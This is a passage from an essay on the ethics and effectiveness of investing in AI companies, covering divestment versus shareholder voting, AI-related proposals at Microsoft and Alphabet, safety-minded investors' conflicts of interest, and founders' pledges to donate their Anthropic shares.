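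In the model, selling works less well than voting. As conscientious investors sell, the price drops and selfish ones buy, so if 10% of investors leave, fewer than 10% of companies change. An investor who cares only about consequences has little reason to sell. Unless the most public-spirited investors would pay most of the cost of prevention themselves, nobody sells and no company changes. Selling can also do harm by pushing a company to adopt a safeguard that costs more than the damage it prevents. Selling works better than voting only when most shareholders are purely selfish, because they would vote the safeguard down.

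In the model, shareholders have a binding vote on a harm whose size everyone knows. But shareholders in AI companies disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, and in several companies the founders can outvote them. *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), an earlier summary by the same economists, cites Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes at Facebook, now Meta, as a case where voice can't work. It also says that a divestment campaign may change what people care about, which the model leaves out. For AI, that change could matter more than the campaign's effect on the share price.

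### How AI proposals have fared

Microsoft has no controlling founder, so shareholders have a fair chance of influencing it. A proposal at its 2025 annual meeting asked the company to report on how well it checks whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. The proposal won over 26% of the vote, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Another 2025 proposal, on data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia, won over 27%. Shareholders will vote on the first proposal again on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors, led by a Catholic religious order, now hold more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million the year before.

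The sponsors object above all to the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. By their account, Microsoft's first review missed this, and a second found it only after journalists had reported it. The press seems to have influenced Microsoft more than the shareholders did. Still, directors can see from a 26% vote that a large minority of owners are unhappy, and the sponsors can cite the gaps in the second review to ask for more.

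At Alphabet, the founders' votes decide most questions. All ten shareholder proposals failed at its meeting in June 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). A proposal to give every share an equal vote won 31% support. Without the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, it would have won an estimated 96%. The other shareholders thus had only about a third of the votes cast, too few to win even if they had all agreed. Another proposal would have given the board's audit committee formal oversight of AI risks, with a focus on human rights. It also failed, although the fund manager Parnassus Investments supported it, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Alphabet's Shareholder Meeting Reveals Governance Challenges in AI and Water Management*.

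Shareholders also asked Alphabet, Meta and Amazon to explain how they would keep their climate promises while AI uses much more electricity. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that all three boards opposed the request and argued that they already publish enough. No environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

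These proposals were for reports, oversight or fairer votes. None was for delaying a model or slowing research, which a company would find much harder to accept. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so a proposal to slow down there would need some of their votes to pass.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to raise such questions at any company. In September 2026 the SEC (2026), the American markets regulator, proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal powers and that state law should govern the matter. The proposal would also abolish the type of public notice that Microsoft's critics used to publish their case. The number of shareholder proposals submitted had already fallen from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026. Microsoft has agreed to keep shareholders' right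 to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026).

### Early backers and pension savers

An early private investor can set conditions before investing, so they don't need a shareholder proposal. They can ask for a board seat, regular access to test results, or a written promise about when the company will stop. The founders may refuse, but they have to listen if they need the money. All of the money also goes to the company, unless the investor is buying out an earlier backer.

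Anyone considering shares in Anthropic's public offering could only accept the terms in the prospectus or stay out. A pension saver has even less say. Suppose a worker has $50,000 in an index fund that invests 2% of its money in one AI developer. The worker has $1,000 in that developer without having chosen it, and the fund manager votes the shares. The worker could avoid the investment only by leaving the fund, and the employer's plan may offer nothing better.

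The early backer therefore answers for much more than the saver does, having known more, chosen freely, contributed more and been able to bargain.

Pension fund managers fall somewhere in between. They did not choose the shares in an index, but they have staff, large holdings and access to executives. They may also have a selfish reason for caution, because a fund that owns shares in almost every company would lose on its other holdings if one AI developer damaged the economy. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a fund could attract customers by promising to vote for public-spirited proposals, which would give savers some say without each of them studying every ballot.

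Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, Axios reports. The public would then share in the profits, and voters would have a financial reason to want the companies to succeed.

### The case for safety-minded investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded research on AI risk for many years. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Two years later he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

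An investor with these concerns can defend owning part of a developer in several ways. If the company would have raised the money anyway, a worried investor replaces an indifferent one without adding to the company's budget. The investor may also learn about dangers early and can argue with the founders in private. If the company succeeds, the profits can pay for safety research.

The first two arguments are in tension. Suppose a developer wants $100 million and ten other investors are waiting. A safety-minded investor does no harm by supplying the money, but has little power to demand conditions, since the founders can turn to someone else. If nobody else is willing, the investor can demand almost anything, but may also have made the company's existence possible. The two arguments fit together best when the founders have other offers and still prefer this investor, perhaps because they share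 the same worries, but then they might have listened without the investment.

A respected investor also helps the company's reputation, and that help is hard to withdraw later. Researchers who trust the investor may be more willing to work there, and the company can use the connection to show that it takes safety seriously.

Money also affects judgement. An investor with a $10 billion stake loses $500 million if the price drops by 5%. When a safety test gives an ambiguous result, that investor has a strong reason to accept the more comforting reading, and may not notice doing so. Tallinn's signature on the pause letter is good evidence that owning shares doesn't always keep people quiet. It is weaker evidence that investors will criticise only the company they own shares in, because the letter addressed every developer at once and an investor has more to lose by singling out their own.

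Safety-minded backing hasn't satisfied Anthropic's critics. Nolan reports that prominent people in the AI safety community broke with the company before its offering. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision of a race to the top. This criticism doesn't prove that other investors would have done better, since they might have pushed for faster releases. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though its founders and early backers were safety-minded.

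Investors can limit the conflict by disclosing their holdings, letting someone without a stake decide which research to fund, or arranging to sell on fixed dates regardless of the news. Investors who sell also give up any influence that came with the shares, which was part of the reason for buying them.

### Profiting when the investment changes nothing

If an investor buys a few existing shares in a company that is doing wrong, and has no effect on the company, is it still wrong to profit from it?

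Many people make an honest living from other people's wrongs. A locksmith earns more after a wave of burglaries, and a lawyer may earn a great deal from a fraud case. We don't blame them, because they help the victims and would lose nothing they are entitled to if the crimes stopped.

Suppose an investor learns that a construction firm is saving money by building a weak dam, and buys its shares from another holder because the savings will raise its profits. The purchase doesn't weaken the dam, but the investor gains only if the firm gets away with endangering the villagers downstream. That seems wrong even if the purchase has no effect on what happens, or it is at least a good reason to think badly of the investor. A shareholder who knows about the dam and has a vote also has some duty to speak up.

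Most AI shareholders are not much like the dam investor. They expect to profit from useful products, and many would be glad if the company sold them safely. Someone who thinks that AI will cure diseases, or that the risk of catastrophe is tiny, can regard the dividend as a fair reward for financial risk. The objection is stronger against an investor who believes that the race itself endangers everyone and buys shares because the race is going well, since that investor's gains come from the same activity as the alleged wrong.

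Shareholders also seem closer than subscribers to taking part, in Kutz's sense. Their shares would lose much of their value if Anthropic gave up research. Someone who buys shares for growth wants the company to build the next model, though a pension saver in an index fund may not.

Broccardo and colleagues trace responsible investing back to at least 1758, when the Quakers' Philadelphia Yearly Meeting told its members to stop holding slaves. The Quakers did this on principle, without first calculating how it would affect the slave trade. Broccardo and colleagues think such reasoning suits activities that people reject outright, but that most investors who worry about carbon emissions only want companies to emit less. Some critics of AI likewise reject it outright, while others only want AI companies to do less harm.

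Unlike a Quaker who freed a slave, though, an investor who sells an AI share doesn't end a wrong, because the buyer collects the same profit from the same conduct. Selling may keep the investor's conscience clear, and that can be a good reason to sell. Berk told Gelfand that he sees nothing wrong with investors who know they are having no effect and still feel good about it, but he objects when fund managers charge them for an effect that doesn't exist.

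### Giving the gains away

Inquisitr reports that Anthropic's seven founders plan to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. That fund, staff pledges and the company's matching gifts could together provide $156 billion for charity.

Giving profits away answers the complaint that someone is getting rich at other people's risk, but it doesn't undo the effects the money had in the meantime. Suppose an investor bought $1,000 of new shares at $83, sold them at $97.17 and donated the $171 gain. Anthropic still has its $979. If $420 of that goes to research compute, the rough assumptions that put the cost of making up for a year's subscription between 13 cents and $130 put the cost of making up for this investment between about $1.50 and $1,500, so the $171 could be far more than enough or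 far too little.

An investor who bought existing shares has much less to make up for, since the company received none of the money. Donating the profits could easily do more good than refusing to buy, because the profits would otherwise go to another buyer who might spend them on themselves. Some donors go further and argue that fearing AI is a reason to hold AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares should rise just when safety research needs more money. The plan fails if the shares crash after an accident, because safety research would need more money then too.

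A pledge to give later also leaves the conflict of interest in place. If Anthropic's value falls from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion, the founders' pledge shrinks from $112 billion to about $75 billion. A founder who expects that money to save lives may find it harder to order a costly delay than one who plans to spend it on themselves. Charities and safety organisations that hope for a share of the $156 billion also have a reason to go easy on Anthropic, though recent criticism of the company shows that many people in the field still speak freely. Selling the shares and giving the money away now would remove the donor's interest in the share price, but the cause would miss out on any later gains.
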